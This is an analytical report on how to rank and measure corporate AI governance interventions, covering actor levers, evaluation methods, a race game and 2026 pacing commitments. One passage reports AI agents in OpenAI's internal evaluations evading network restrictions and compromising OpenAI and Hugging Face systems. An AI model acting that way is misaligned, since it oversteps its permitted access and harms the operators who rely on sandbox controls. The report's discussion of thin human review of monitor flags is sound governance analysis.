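# Which Corporate AI Governance Interventions Work Best, and How Their Effectiveness Could Be Measured

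## The levers on AI companies and what it means for one to work

AI corporate governance covers how people inside and outside a company manage, finance, oversee and regulate its AI work. It matters because companies do so much of the most ambitious AI work. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2021), a research nonprofit, corporations ran about half of all projects aimed at artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks), far more than any other kind of institution.

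Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) wrote what they believed to be the first survey of the field, *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*. It covers everything about how corporations "are managed, operated, regulated, and financed", whereas introductions to corporate governance often centre on shareholders, directors and the chief executive. This broad definition includes both an engineer's choice of training data and a European regulation. The survey leaves out people whom AI affects but who cannot act on it, such as future generations, though it counts their interests as part of the public interest.

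The survey covers nine types of actor. Each has levers, which are actions meant to change what an AI company does. The table gives one lever for each type of actor, with a limit that Cihon and colleagues noted on how well it works.

| Actor | One lever | A limit on it |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Require a risk review before every release | Written policies may never reach daily work |
| Workers | Sign an open letter to top management | Managers can retaliate, and staff who are easy to replace carry less weight |
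| Investors | Put a resolution to a shareholder vote | Most resolutions do not bind the company, and founders hold most of the votes at some companies |
| Business partners and competitors | As an insurer, refuse cover to a company without a risk-management framework | Some AI risks are too new or too extreme to price |
| Industry consortia | Turn members' good practice into a formal standard | The same bodies can lobby against the public interest |
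| Nonprofits | Test a product and publish its faults | Money is short, and some of it comes from AI companies |
| The public | Move to a competitor's product | Moving takes effort, and friends may stay behind on the old service |
| The media | Publish leaked documents about a project | Early research is hard for reporters to see |
| Governments | Pass a law with binding duties and fines | Enforcement is expensive and often weak |

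"Management" in this scheme means everyone with authority over other staff, from the chief executive down to a team lead. A team lead therefore counts as both a manager of the team and a worker under the executives.

Cihon and colleagues required the levers in all nine rows to affect at least one phase in the life of an AI system, because a lever that affects none changes no actual system. They took the phases from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. A company designs the system and gathers its data, then tests it, then puts it into production, then operates and monitors it. The requirement excludes an ethics charter that no engineer consults. It also helps show which groups can influence which phases. Customers and reporters mostly see finished products, while researchers who are free to choose how they work shape the design long before outsiders hear of it.

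These phases lead up to a launch, a sequence that fits frontier AI companies (those developing the most capable general-purpose models) less well than it did in 2021. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is a primer on governing internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. A system can do harm at that stage. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July 2026. The agents compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No product launch was involved, so a consumer boycott or sales ban would have had no launch to target. The paper describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, after those about which training environments to filter, which evaluations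 to run and which incidents to class as minor.

Cihon and colleagues mapped the levers but did not rank them, beyond calling management "perhaps the most important" type of actor. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum worked, wrote in its summary that some opportunities are clearly more important than others, but that the paper does not try to evaluate their effectiveness.

Their reason was that the quality of an opportunity depends heavily on context and on the technology, and much of the assessment therefore has to be done case by case. The force of the staff letter, for example, depends on whether the company could replace the people who signed, whether its managers listen, and whether staff know about the project. These conditions differ between companies and change over time. Cihon and colleagues expected workers' influence to fade if the supply of AI specialists outgrew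 demand. They also described their cases as, to some extent, a convenience sample, drawn mostly from large companies in the United States and Europe. Such a sample can show that a lever sometimes works, but not how often.

This is a good argument against a single ranking for all companies and all years, but a weaker one against comparing interventions at all. Anyone who decides case by case still has to compare the options in each case, and to do that they need to know what they are comparing.

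### From a lever to less harm

Suppose a company begins to assess the risks of each model before release. Several levers might have led to this practice, such as a manager's order, an insurer's condition or a law. Proof that risk assessments prevent harm would not show which lever a campaigner should use, and a law could make companies carry out assessments that do no good. Much confusion about "what works" in AI governance comes from treating evidence about a practice as evidence about a lever, or the reverse.

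Professional evaluators set out the whole chain before they measure anything. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guidance on evaluating public programmes, divides the chain into inputs, outputs, outcomes and impact. For a law on AI risk assessment, the inputs would be the drafting and the enforcement staff, the outputs would be the assessments that companies file, the outcome would be releases that companies delay or alter, and the impact would be fewer people harmed. Each step from one stage to the next depends on an assumption. The guidance suggests that evaluators also write down the "negative programme theory", meaning all the reasons a step might not happen. For risk assessments, these could include staff writing the document after the decision, the assessor never seeing the full model, or the finding going to someone who can't hold up a release.

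A voluntary commitment can fail at the first step if the company doesn't do what it promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on what they disclosed about their promises to the US government, and 11 score zero on the promise to secure their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company with a zero may have done nothing or may have disclosed nothing, so a promise alone is weak evidence that a company has acted on it.

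Even when a practice follows a lever, the lever may not have caused it. One of the *Magenta Book*'s standard questions tests for this: "What would have happened anyway?" The answer is called the counterfactual. Cihon and colleagues ran into this problem with three companies that stopped selling facial recognition to police shortly after one another in 2020. The companies may have copied one another, or they may equally have acted independently amid that year's protests.

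Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so evaluators usually estimate it with a comparison group of companies or sites that the lever did not affect. If accidents fall by 10% at factories that inspectors visited and by 8% at similar factories that they did not visit, the visits account for about two percentage points of the fall. The UK government's *Test and Learn*, a companion guide from May 2026, follows common usage and calls the comparison group "the counterfactual". Distinguishing the two is safer, because a comparison group may not show what would have happened without the lever, for example if inspectors chose the worst factories first.

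AI companies are hard to evaluate with comparison groups. According to UK government guidance, comparison works best when an intervention is distinct and stable, affects many people or groups but not all of them, and has a large effect that shows quickly. But there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, they watch one another, a law usually applies to all of them on the same day, and the practices being evaluated change every few months. An evaluator can sometimes do without a comparison group because the cause is obvious, as when a village gets piped water and people then spend less time fetching it. The guidance allows this only when the evaluator can be confident that nothing else would have changed, which is hard to claim about an AI company over more than a few weeks. That leaves theory-based evaluation, in which the evaluator writes out the causal chain and rival explanations,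 then looks for evidence specific enough to tell them apart.

Such chains usually contain a mediator, a step through which a cause works. For example, a manager might read a staff letter, or read about it in the press, and halt a project. The manager's decision is the mediator and a real part of the explanation, but it does not show that the manager would have acted without the letter.

### Four factors and a cost

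Those distinctions fit into a rough working measure:

effect = p × h × s × d

The variable p is the increase in the probability that a decision changes. If managers had a 30% chance of dropping a project anyway and a letter raises that chance to 50%, p is 0.20, so p already accounts for the counterfactual. The variable h is the harm that a changed decision would avoid, in whatever unit the person asking cares about. The variable s is the share of that benefit that rivals do not undo, and d is the share of the relevant period for which the change lasts. If the relevant period is four years and a pause lasts two, d is 0.5.

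Economic development agencies make similar deductions. Scottish Enterprise (2024), for example, calculates a project's net impact by adjusting its gross impact for deadweight, displacement, leakage and multipliers. Deadweight is what would have happened anyway, which p accounts for. Displacement is activity that shrinks in one place because it grew in another, and s makes a related adjustment.

For frontier AI companies, s may be the factor that matters most. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each company can slow its own work but not its competitors'. A company that pauses alone may fall far behind without making anyone safer, in which case s is close to zero. The value of s depends on the harm. If a company repairs a chatbot that gave its users bad medical advice, those users benefit whatever competitors do. If it withholds a model with a dangerous capability and a rival releases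 an equivalent three months later, almost none of the benefit remains.

The table applies the measure to a staff campaign at one company and a push by campaign groups for a law covering several companies. All the numbers are invented. The law's p is low because most bills fail.

| | p | h | s | d | Effect | Cost | Effect per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff campaign at one company | 0.20 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
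| Law covering several companies | 0.05 | 300 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 12.15 | 10 | 1.2 |
| The same law, with less chance of success | 0.02 | 300 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.86 | 10 | 0.5 |

The law does more than twice as much good as the campaign if p is 0.05, but slightly less good than the campaign if p is 0.02. The break-even point is about 0.021, so the ranking depends on whether the push for a law raises the chance of change by two percentage points or by five, and data on a few companies probably could not distinguish the two. If the law takes ten times the effort, the campaign yields more per unit of effort at either value of p. A person with a fixed budget and many small options should use the last column. Someone who must pick one option, and can afford either, should compare each option's effect minus what the money would have achieved elsewhere.

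One problem with the measure is that it multiplies averages, which gives the right answer only when the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose the bill has an even chance of ending up strong or weak. The strong version would avoid 500 units of harm but has a p of only 0.01, because companies will fight it. The weak version would avoid 100 and has a p of 0.09. The averages are still 0.05 and 300, which multiply to 15. But the strong version is worth 5 and the weak one 9, so the true average is 7, less than half that figure. After the deductions for rivals and duration, the law is worth 5.67, barely more than the campaign.

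Effects can also be negative. Cihon and colleagues warned that hostile campaigns by nonprofits may galvanise opposition, and that people who resent a regulation may do more of what it discourages than they would have without it. Imitation, by contrast, increases an intervention's benefits. Multinational companies often apply the strictest jurisdiction's rules everywhere, a pattern called the "California Effect" or "Brussels Effect", and competitors sometimes copy a good practice voluntarily. Since s cannot exceed 1, harm avoided at imitating companies should be counted in h.

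No one has measured all four factors for any lever on an AI company. The formula is useful because it shows which guess the conclusion depends on most. That guess is the law's p in the example, and it would nearly always be s in an argument about a unilateral pause.

### Levers that work together

Multiplying this way assumes that each lever has an effect of its own, which is often untrue. Cihon and colleagues found that progress often depends on several actors at once. They singled out a leak to the press followed by an open letter from staff as a powerful sequence.

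Suppose a project will certainly go ahead if nobody objects. A leak or a staff letter alone has a 5% chance of ending it, and both together have a 40% chance. (These figures are invented too.) The letter therefore adds 5 percentage points if there is no leak and 35 if there is one, and the leak's effect depends on the letter in the same way. If the leaker and the staff each report the difference they made given that the other acted, their claims add up to 70 points, although the total effect is 40. If each reports what they would have achieved alone, the claims add up to 10.

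The difficulty arises even though all the probabilities in this example are known. The geneticist Lewontin made the same point about heredity and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). When two bricklayers put up a wall together, we can count how many bricks each of them laid. If one only prepares the mortar while the other does all the laying, measuring their shares by the volume of material makes no sense. Lewontin argued that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to divide a single result into amounts due to each.

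Lewontin also argued that the average effect of one cause depends on how common the other cause is in the population studied, so averaging does not solve the problem. A researcher would find that letters add 32 percentage points on average in a year when leaks accompany nine letters in ten, but only 8 in a year when leaks accompany one in ten. Both figures are correct, but neither is a constant that carries over to the next company. Lewontin thought researchers should study the full table of results for each combination of causes. For the project, that table has four entries: 0% with neither lever, 5% with either one alone, and 40% with both.

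The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a well-known way to divide the 40 points regardless. It is the average of what a contributor adds on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Whichever of the leak and the letter comes first adds 5 and the other adds 35, so each gets 20, and the credits sum to the total. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends the method over simple counterfactuals, partly because counterfactuals sometimes give silly answers. For example, Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and if either had never lived, the other would still have invented it. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero on a discovery that plainly mattered, whereas the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

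This is an attractive rule for sharing credit because equal contributors get equal shares, and someone who changes nothing in any combination gets nothing. But it is a misleading guide to action. The figure of 20 doesn't help staff decide whether to write a letter, because the letter's value depends on whether there is a leak. The letter is worth 35 points if the leak has already happened and 5 if no leak is coming. If staff think a leak has probability q, and that their letter will not change q, the letter's expected value is 5 + 30q, which equals 20 only when q is one half.

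The credits also depend on how one counts the contributors. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity sends vaccination reminders on top of a government programme and earns credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the government is instead counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit drops to about 45,000, although the number of vaccinations is the same. Likewise, if the source and the reporter behind the leak are counted as two contributors, neither of whom can produce it alone, the letter's share falls from 20 to 15 and the source and reporter get 12.5 each.

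Sempere would go further and have people choose projects by Shapley value. The argument rests on cases such as one where twenty people can either all join a project worth 100, which needs every one of them, or each run a separate project worth 10. Anyone who looks only at counterfactual impact counts the full 100 as the value of joining, so they all join and the group produces 100 instead of 200. This is a real failure, but a group that can talk would see that 200 is more than 100 without dividing any credit, and a person who cannot influence the other nineteen does better to work out what they are likely to do.

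Governments that fund climate projects abroad face the same problem and often settle for a weaker claim. The UK government's *Supplementary guidance to ICF results methodology notes* (2025), which covers its international climate finance, counts results as additional only if they go beyond what would have happened otherwise. For technical assistance, it accepts that evaluators often cannot quantify how much of a result the assistance caused, and it allows them to argue instead that the assistance contributed. "The letter was one of the things that ended the project" is a contribution claim, and in many cases the evidence on AI companies supports nothing stronger.

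### Whose ranking

Even if someone filled in all the numbers, the ranking would still depend on what counts as harm. Cihon and colleagues listed several ways to define the public interest (costs and benefits, voters' preferences, fundamental rights and duties). They rejected the view that companies should aim solely at profit for shareholders, but did not choose among the other definitions. They asked later researchers to be more specific, because different definitions lead to different standards for evaluation.

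The choice affects the formula through h. For example, one lever might stop a company from selling facial recognition to the police, while another might make it test whether its model helps people build weapons. Someone who adds up harms and benefits will weigh wrongful arrests against a small chance of mass casualties, and the result may depend on whether they count people not yet born. Someone who goes by voters' preferences might find that a majority wants the police to have the software, which would make h negative for the sales ban. Someone who believes that wrongful identification violates a right may refuse to put the two harms on one scale. That person can still use the formula to compare two ways of ending the sales, but not to choose between ending the sales and working on weapons testing.

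Which mechanism is best also depends on who holds authority. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use under four arrangements: national regulation, agreements between states, industry self-regulation, and rules set by marketplaces and platforms. In the paper's narrower sense, a mechanism is a "lever" if it is central to what the actors in charge can do. No mechanism is a lever under all four arrangements. Only one, restricting the jurisdictions where a model may run, is a lever under three, and six are levers under none. These ratings are analysts' judgements about feasibility and do not measure the mechanisms' effects.

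A regulator's options resemble those in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a computer simulation in which the regulator can ask for voluntary commitments, publish advisories, require safety disclosures, commission audits, impose sanctions, open an emergency investigation, and issue guidance on who is liable when others deploy an open model. A worker at an AI company has none of these powers but can raise a concern in a meeting, sign a letter, talk to a reporter, or leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the laboratories were gambling with people's lives, just before the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, stayed and said publicly that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI under control.

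Top management has more levers, but they too leave gaps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that the industry must slow down, and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Each could grant access to his own company but could not set the pace at the other's. Outside evaluators, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, can look and warn but not stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their borders.

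A funder's grant affects an AI company only through somebody else. Cihon and colleagues thought that philanthropists and researchers would benefit from guidance on which actors to support, but left such support out of their framework. For a funder, p has to cover whether the charity would have found the money elsewhere, whether the grant makes its campaign more likely to succeed, and whether the campaign then changes what the company does.

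In the invented example, the law's value depends heavily on who is acting. Its h, s and d multiply to 243 for everyone, but people differ in how much they can raise the chance of change. A legislator with the deciding vote might raise it by 0.5, which makes the law worth about 120 to that person, far more than anything else in the table. A foundation that pays for one policy analyst might add 0.002, which makes the law worth about 0.5. An engineer who writes to a representative might add 0.0001, which makes it worth about 0.02, while the staff campaign is worth 5 if that engineer can organise it.

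## Arguments for and against the primacy of management

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, a 2021 survey of ways to influence corporate AI governance, calls management "an important—perhaps the most important—type of actor in corporate governance". The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also hedges, saying that management "in particular can often be especially influential". Both claims are based on an account of what managers are able to do rather than on measurement.

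### What managers control

Cihon and colleagues describe four ways managers influence AI governance. Managers set policies, such as a rule against selling to police forces. They run processes that turn a policy into routine work, such as a review that every model must pass. They create structures, such as an ethics board or a risk team. They also shape the company's culture through recruitment, training and pay.

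OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 is an example of a company turning a policy into a process. Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, staff were to weigh safety and security when deciding what to publish. OpenAI then released GPT-2 in phases and reviewed the social effects of each phase before deciding on the next. Cihon and colleagues had to infer that managers were responsible for this, partly because OpenAI's chief scientist was on the team.

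Governance structures such as ethics boards have a mixed record. The police supplier Axon followed its ethics board's advice not to sell facial recognition to police. Google dissolved an outside advisory council soon after launching it, amid an outcry over its members. In both cases, managers decided how much influence the structure had. As for culture, OpenAI tied pay to following its charter, but Cihon and colleagues could not tell what else the dominant companies were doing to ensure their principles were followed.

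Managers also know about projects earlier than outsiders do and can act on them sooner. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who argued that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards together in the meantime. As of November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

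Managers also hire, promote and dismiss the workers who might object to a project, and they decide how easily those workers can organise. Google, for instance, put moderators on its internal discussion forums and ended the regular meetings where staff could address executives.

### If every lever passes through management

The last argument for the primacy of management is that the other levers mostly work by changing managers' decisions. Staff who write an open letter are asking managers to stop something, and a boycott gives managers a reason to. Even shareholders, who can in principle replace the board, usually have to persuade managers. Activist investors launched 205 campaigns in 2019 and won only 76 board seats, according to a study that Cihon and colleagues cite.

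This is roughly true, but it proves very little. A jury's foreman announces every verdict, but few trials would end differently with another foreman. Similarly, a manager can mediate every outside pressure without making any difference of their own. The table gives invented probabilities that each of two companies delays a risky release.

| | Weak outside pressure | Strong outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
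| Company A, cautious manager | 15% | 75% |
| Company A, ambitious manager | 10% | 70% |
| Company B, cautious manager | 65% | 75% |
| Company B, ambitious manager | 10% | 20% |

Suppose a manager makes every decision at each of two companies. At company A, replacing the manager changes the chance of a delay by 5 percentage points, while changing the pressure on the manager changes it by 60. At company B, replacing the manager changes it by 55 points and changing the pressure changes it by 10. "Every lever passes through management" describes both companies equally well, but a campaigner should work for a law at company A and for a different chief executive at company B.

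The importance of management depends on how much outcomes would differ under other managers facing the same pressures. Economists have come closest to measuring this in other industries, by studying managers who change firms. Among frontier AI companies, the closest thing to a test is OpenAI's dismissal and reinstatement of its chief executive in 2023. Even a large difference between managers would not establish that interventions should target them, because that also depends on whether anyone can persuade or replace them.

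Some interventions also bypass managers. Cihon and colleagues write that academic norms, conference requirements and personal values may influence researchers in fundamental research groups more than managers do. In 2020, the machine learning conference NeurIPS began requiring a statement of social impact with each paper, which applied directly to researchers at companies.

The claim's strength also depends on who counts as a manager, since the 2021 survey counts team leads and middle managers as both managers and workers. Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed after a dispute over a paper critical of large language models, fit both categories as co-lead of its Ethical AI team.

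If management includes every team lead, the claim that it matters most is hard to dispute but not very informative, since people with authority make most of a company's decisions. The claim is much more disputable if management means only top management, because a few executives would then have to matter more than thousands of staff, the shareholders and the state. A single event can support the broad claim and undermine the narrow one. For example, a team lead who refuses to ship an untested model shows that managers in the broad sense have influence and that executives' power is limited. The 2026 argument over the pace of AI development is about top management.

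### How little room managers may have

Opponents accept that managers make the decisions but argue that they have little discretion, because competition, money, staff and law narrow their choices. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money". On this view, regulation changes what companies do by changing what is profitable, and appealing to a chief executive's conscience is a poor substitute.

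Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as an example of the force of competition, because Boeing hid the airliner's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The example is not clear-cut, since competition explains why Boeing was in a hurry, but other managers in the same hurry might have told the pilots about the limitations.

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that in the eleven months to August 2026 Anthropic signed agreements, many of them lasting years, for up to $517 billion of computing power. A company with such bills needs fast-growing revenue, and they conclude that investors' money will keep the companies from slowing down. But managers signed those agreements, so the commitments that limit a chief executive in 2027 result from a chief executive's choices in 2026.

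Scarce staff limit managers' choices, since a company could lose researchers who want to build if it slows down, or those who are worried if it speeds up. Any company may legally slow down alone, but antitrust rules can forbid competitors to agree to slow down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support. The risk is real enough that Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, offered the companies legal advice on it.

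### A race between two companies

A small game shows when competition would leave managers no choice. Companies A and B each choose either to race or to pace, which means slowing down until safety work catches up. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, using invented numbers. The letter c is the loss each company expects from a catastrophe, which becomes possible if either company races.

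| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | −c, 4 − c |
| **A races** | 4 − c, −c | 1 − c, 1 − c |

Suppose c is zero. If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 1 when both could have had 3. A new chief executive at A would change nothing unless that person cared about something other than these payoffs.

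Once c is greater than 1, A's best choice depends on B's. If B paces, A does better to pace too, because 3 is more than 4 − c. If B races, A still does better to race, since the danger exists anyway and racing at least wins a share of the market. Let q be the probability that B will pace. Pacing rather than racing gains A c − 1 if B paces and loses it 1 if B races, so pacing is worthwhile if q(c − 1) > 1 − q, which simplifies to q > 1/c. For pacing to be worthwhile, a manager who estimates c at 1.25 has to be more than 80% sure that the rival will pace, but if the estimate is 4, the threshold falls to 25%.

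Managers judge both c and q for themselves, so two managers under identical pressures could reasonably choose differently. Outside factors can also affect both. A frightening incident raises managers' estimates of c, and evaluators who can confirm that a rival is keeping its word raise q.

The game assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If joining the race would add more than 1 to A's expected loss, A should pace even while B races. Much of the disagreement over unilateral pauses is about whether a second racer adds that much danger.

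*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes a fuller model from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The model adds the capability gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. It has four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both would rather pause but fear that the other will not, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The column places Amodei's plan, as it concerns China, in the last group. In the model, that situation ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but restricting its chip supply does not end it.

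### What the heads of the laboratories said, and then did

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote in an essay, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saw the essay as the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from public release.

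NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) traces these statements to a call from Anthropic in June and remarks by Altman in July. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had also petitioned the US government to help pace automated AI development. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed too, joining his staff in asking the government to act.

Rosenbacke and colleagues summarize the leaders' position as "none of them can slow down alone." This is literally false, because any company can choose to train its next model later, but it makes sense if it means that one company's delay does not slow progress at the frontier. Amodei's plan fits this second meaning, since Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own, but limits on the rate of progress would need coordination across the industry.

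David Sacks, who chairs the US President's council of advisers on science and technology, treated slowing down as a choice the companies could simply make. "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and Altman in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that because their companies had a duopoly and said their lead was widening, they should "go ahead" and slow down without asking for new laws. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that distant competitors leave them no choice, though the two companies in a duopoly still race each other. Sacks also wrote that customers' wish for predictable models and the fear of product-liability suits already made slowing down good business. If so, most competent managers would slow down, and the courts and the market would deserve the credit.

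Eleven weeks later, there were actions to judge as well as statements. On 30 November, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work, although smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

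*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The same prospectus warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

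Managers can therefore slow a frontier AI company without a law or a rival's consent, at least by weeks and perhaps by a few months. The Mythos case suggests that a company in the lead can give up some of that lead to be cautious, an option that a company behind does not have. Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry but imposed 14 days on his own company, Anthropic, which gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. Some of that gap may be because Anthropic's period is an experiment, since he said that it could grow, but the gap is about what the race argument would predict.

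Managers seem to have some discretion over financial decisions too. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) reports that Altman ruled out listing OpenAI on the stock market in 2026 because of safety concerns and said "we don't feel pressure on that". Anthropic listed in November and raised $81.3 billion, though the two companies' finances may differ too much for a clean comparison. More generally, Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act in ways that are not obvious. Outsiders therefore can't always tell whether a decision was forced.

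### When AI does the research

Cihon and colleagues observed in 2021 that a shortage of AI specialists made managers more inclined to accept workers' demands. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how the shortage can also spread a practice between companies. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that after a few have done this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party and doesn't say how many cases he has seen. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may name a practice merely to seem a good cultural fit. But if Amodei is right, a manager's choice can change rivals' behaviour as long as all the companies are short of specialists.

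Cihon and colleagues expected that AI able to do most human work would give companies far more economic and political power, which could make managers and investors more important. They added that it might also lead governments to get involved.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) divides the handover of research to AI agents into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. The handover of the work itself is nearly complete. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code that the company merges, and the share of its research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Review is moving the same way. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people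 read about 50 of them. Decisions have moved least, as senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still approve the steps that would be hard to reverse.

Automating work with AI agents may at first strengthen the few workers who remain essential. Suppose that a project takes 100 hours, 20 of which need a person. Saving 10 of those hours makes the project about 11% faster. Once agents do the other 80 hours' work in almost no time, saving the same 10 hours roughly doubles the speed. A walkout by these workers would then do the company great harm, but for the same reason the company would gain a great deal by automating their work. Their leverage probably rises and then collapses, while workers whose tasks agents already do lose theirs sooner. Workers also become less able to leak information, because fewer people see what is going on.

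So far the shift favours top management, as the 2021 survey expected, but this may not last. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier AI companies expect AI agents to be developing their own successors, without human direction or approval, between 2027 and 2028. They see competition as one of the main causes, because waiting for a person to make each decision slows the company down. A chief executive who let agents approve training runs and releases would lose most of their influence, even if they kept their title. The race game also applies to this choice if "pace" is replaced with "keep people in charge of approvals".

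### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different expectations, which later evidence can bear on.

| Situation | If managers have wide discretion | If outside pressures decide |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with similar rivals, finances and laws | Practices stay different for years | Practices converge |
| A new chief executive under unchanged pressures | Practices change and stay changed | Practices soon return to what they were |
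| A new pressure that reaches all companies | Companies respond very differently | Companies respond alike |
| A rival overtakes a company that has slowed down | The company keeps to its delay | The company drops the delay |

Anthropic may soon provide a case of the last kind. Amodei has promised to extend the pretraining delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January 2027. An extension would be good evidence of discretion if a competitor had already overtaken Anthropic, but little evidence if Anthropic were still ahead.

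The evidence of 2026 fits a mixed view better than either extreme. On this view, managers have less discretion when a choice requires more sacrifice from the company and when the company's lead is smaller. If this view is right, differences between managers should mostly affect practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report, and should affect more demanding ones only at companies that are ahead. Workers' letters and resignations should also change fewer decisions as AI agents lead more of the research.

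Convergence is the hardest of these signs to interpret. If five companies adopt the same practice within a year, they may have responded to a common pressure, or one manager may have acted first and the others copied. The order and timing of adoption help distinguish these explanations. If one company adopted the practice well before any law, customer or insurer required it, and its rivals then followed, that is evidence of its managers' influence, even though all five companies end up with the same practice.

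## Experiments and panel studies from other industries

There are too few frontier AI companies for most statistical comparisons, but researchers in other industries can compare thousands of factories and listed firms, and occasionally a regulator agrees to choose at random which firms receive an intervention. Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of a governance intervention on whole AI companies. Public audits of facial analysis products come closer than most studies, because the auditors named some companies and left others out, but they did not choose the companies at random.

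If a regulator picks factories to inspect by lottery, the inspected and uninspected factories are similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured. This solves the main problem with comparison groups. Without a lottery, researchers can run a panel study, which follows the same firms over many years, and look for changes whose timing had nothing to do with the firms' own plans, such as a chief executive's sudden death or a shareholder vote decided by a few shares.

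### Managers who change firms

Economists cannot separate an executive's influence from the firm's if the executive spends a whole career there. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) therefore looked for top executives who had moved. They found slightly over 500 who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large US firms between 1969 and 1999, across about 600 firms in total.

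They estimated a "manager fixed effect" for each person, which is how far a firm's figures depart from what one would expect whenever that person is there. Suppose firm A would normally spend 4% of its sales on research and firm B 8%. If A spends 6% under a certain manager, and B spends 10% after the same manager moves there, the manager's fixed effect is two percentage points. The general equation is:

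y = firm + year + bX + manager + error

Here y is the firm's figure for one year, X stands for features of the firm that change over time, such as size and cash flow, b is the weight on those features, and the error is whatever remains. The table gives the percentage of the variation in y that the equation explains, adjusted for the number of variables.

| Decision or result | Without managers | With chief executives | With finance chiefs and other top executives too |
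|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 91 | 94 | 96 |
| Number of acquisitions | 25 | 28 | 36 |
| Debt | 39 | 39 | 41 |
| Dividends | 65 | 71 | 72 |
| Research and development | 78 | 79 | 83 |
| Return on assets | 72 | 74 | 77 |

Chief executives account for most of the increase in dividends but little of the increase in research spending or acquisitions. Division heads and chief operating officers account for most of the increase in acquisitions. Taken at face value, this favours a definition of management that includes executives below the chief executive, though the division heads and chief operating officers were still among the best-paid people at their firms.

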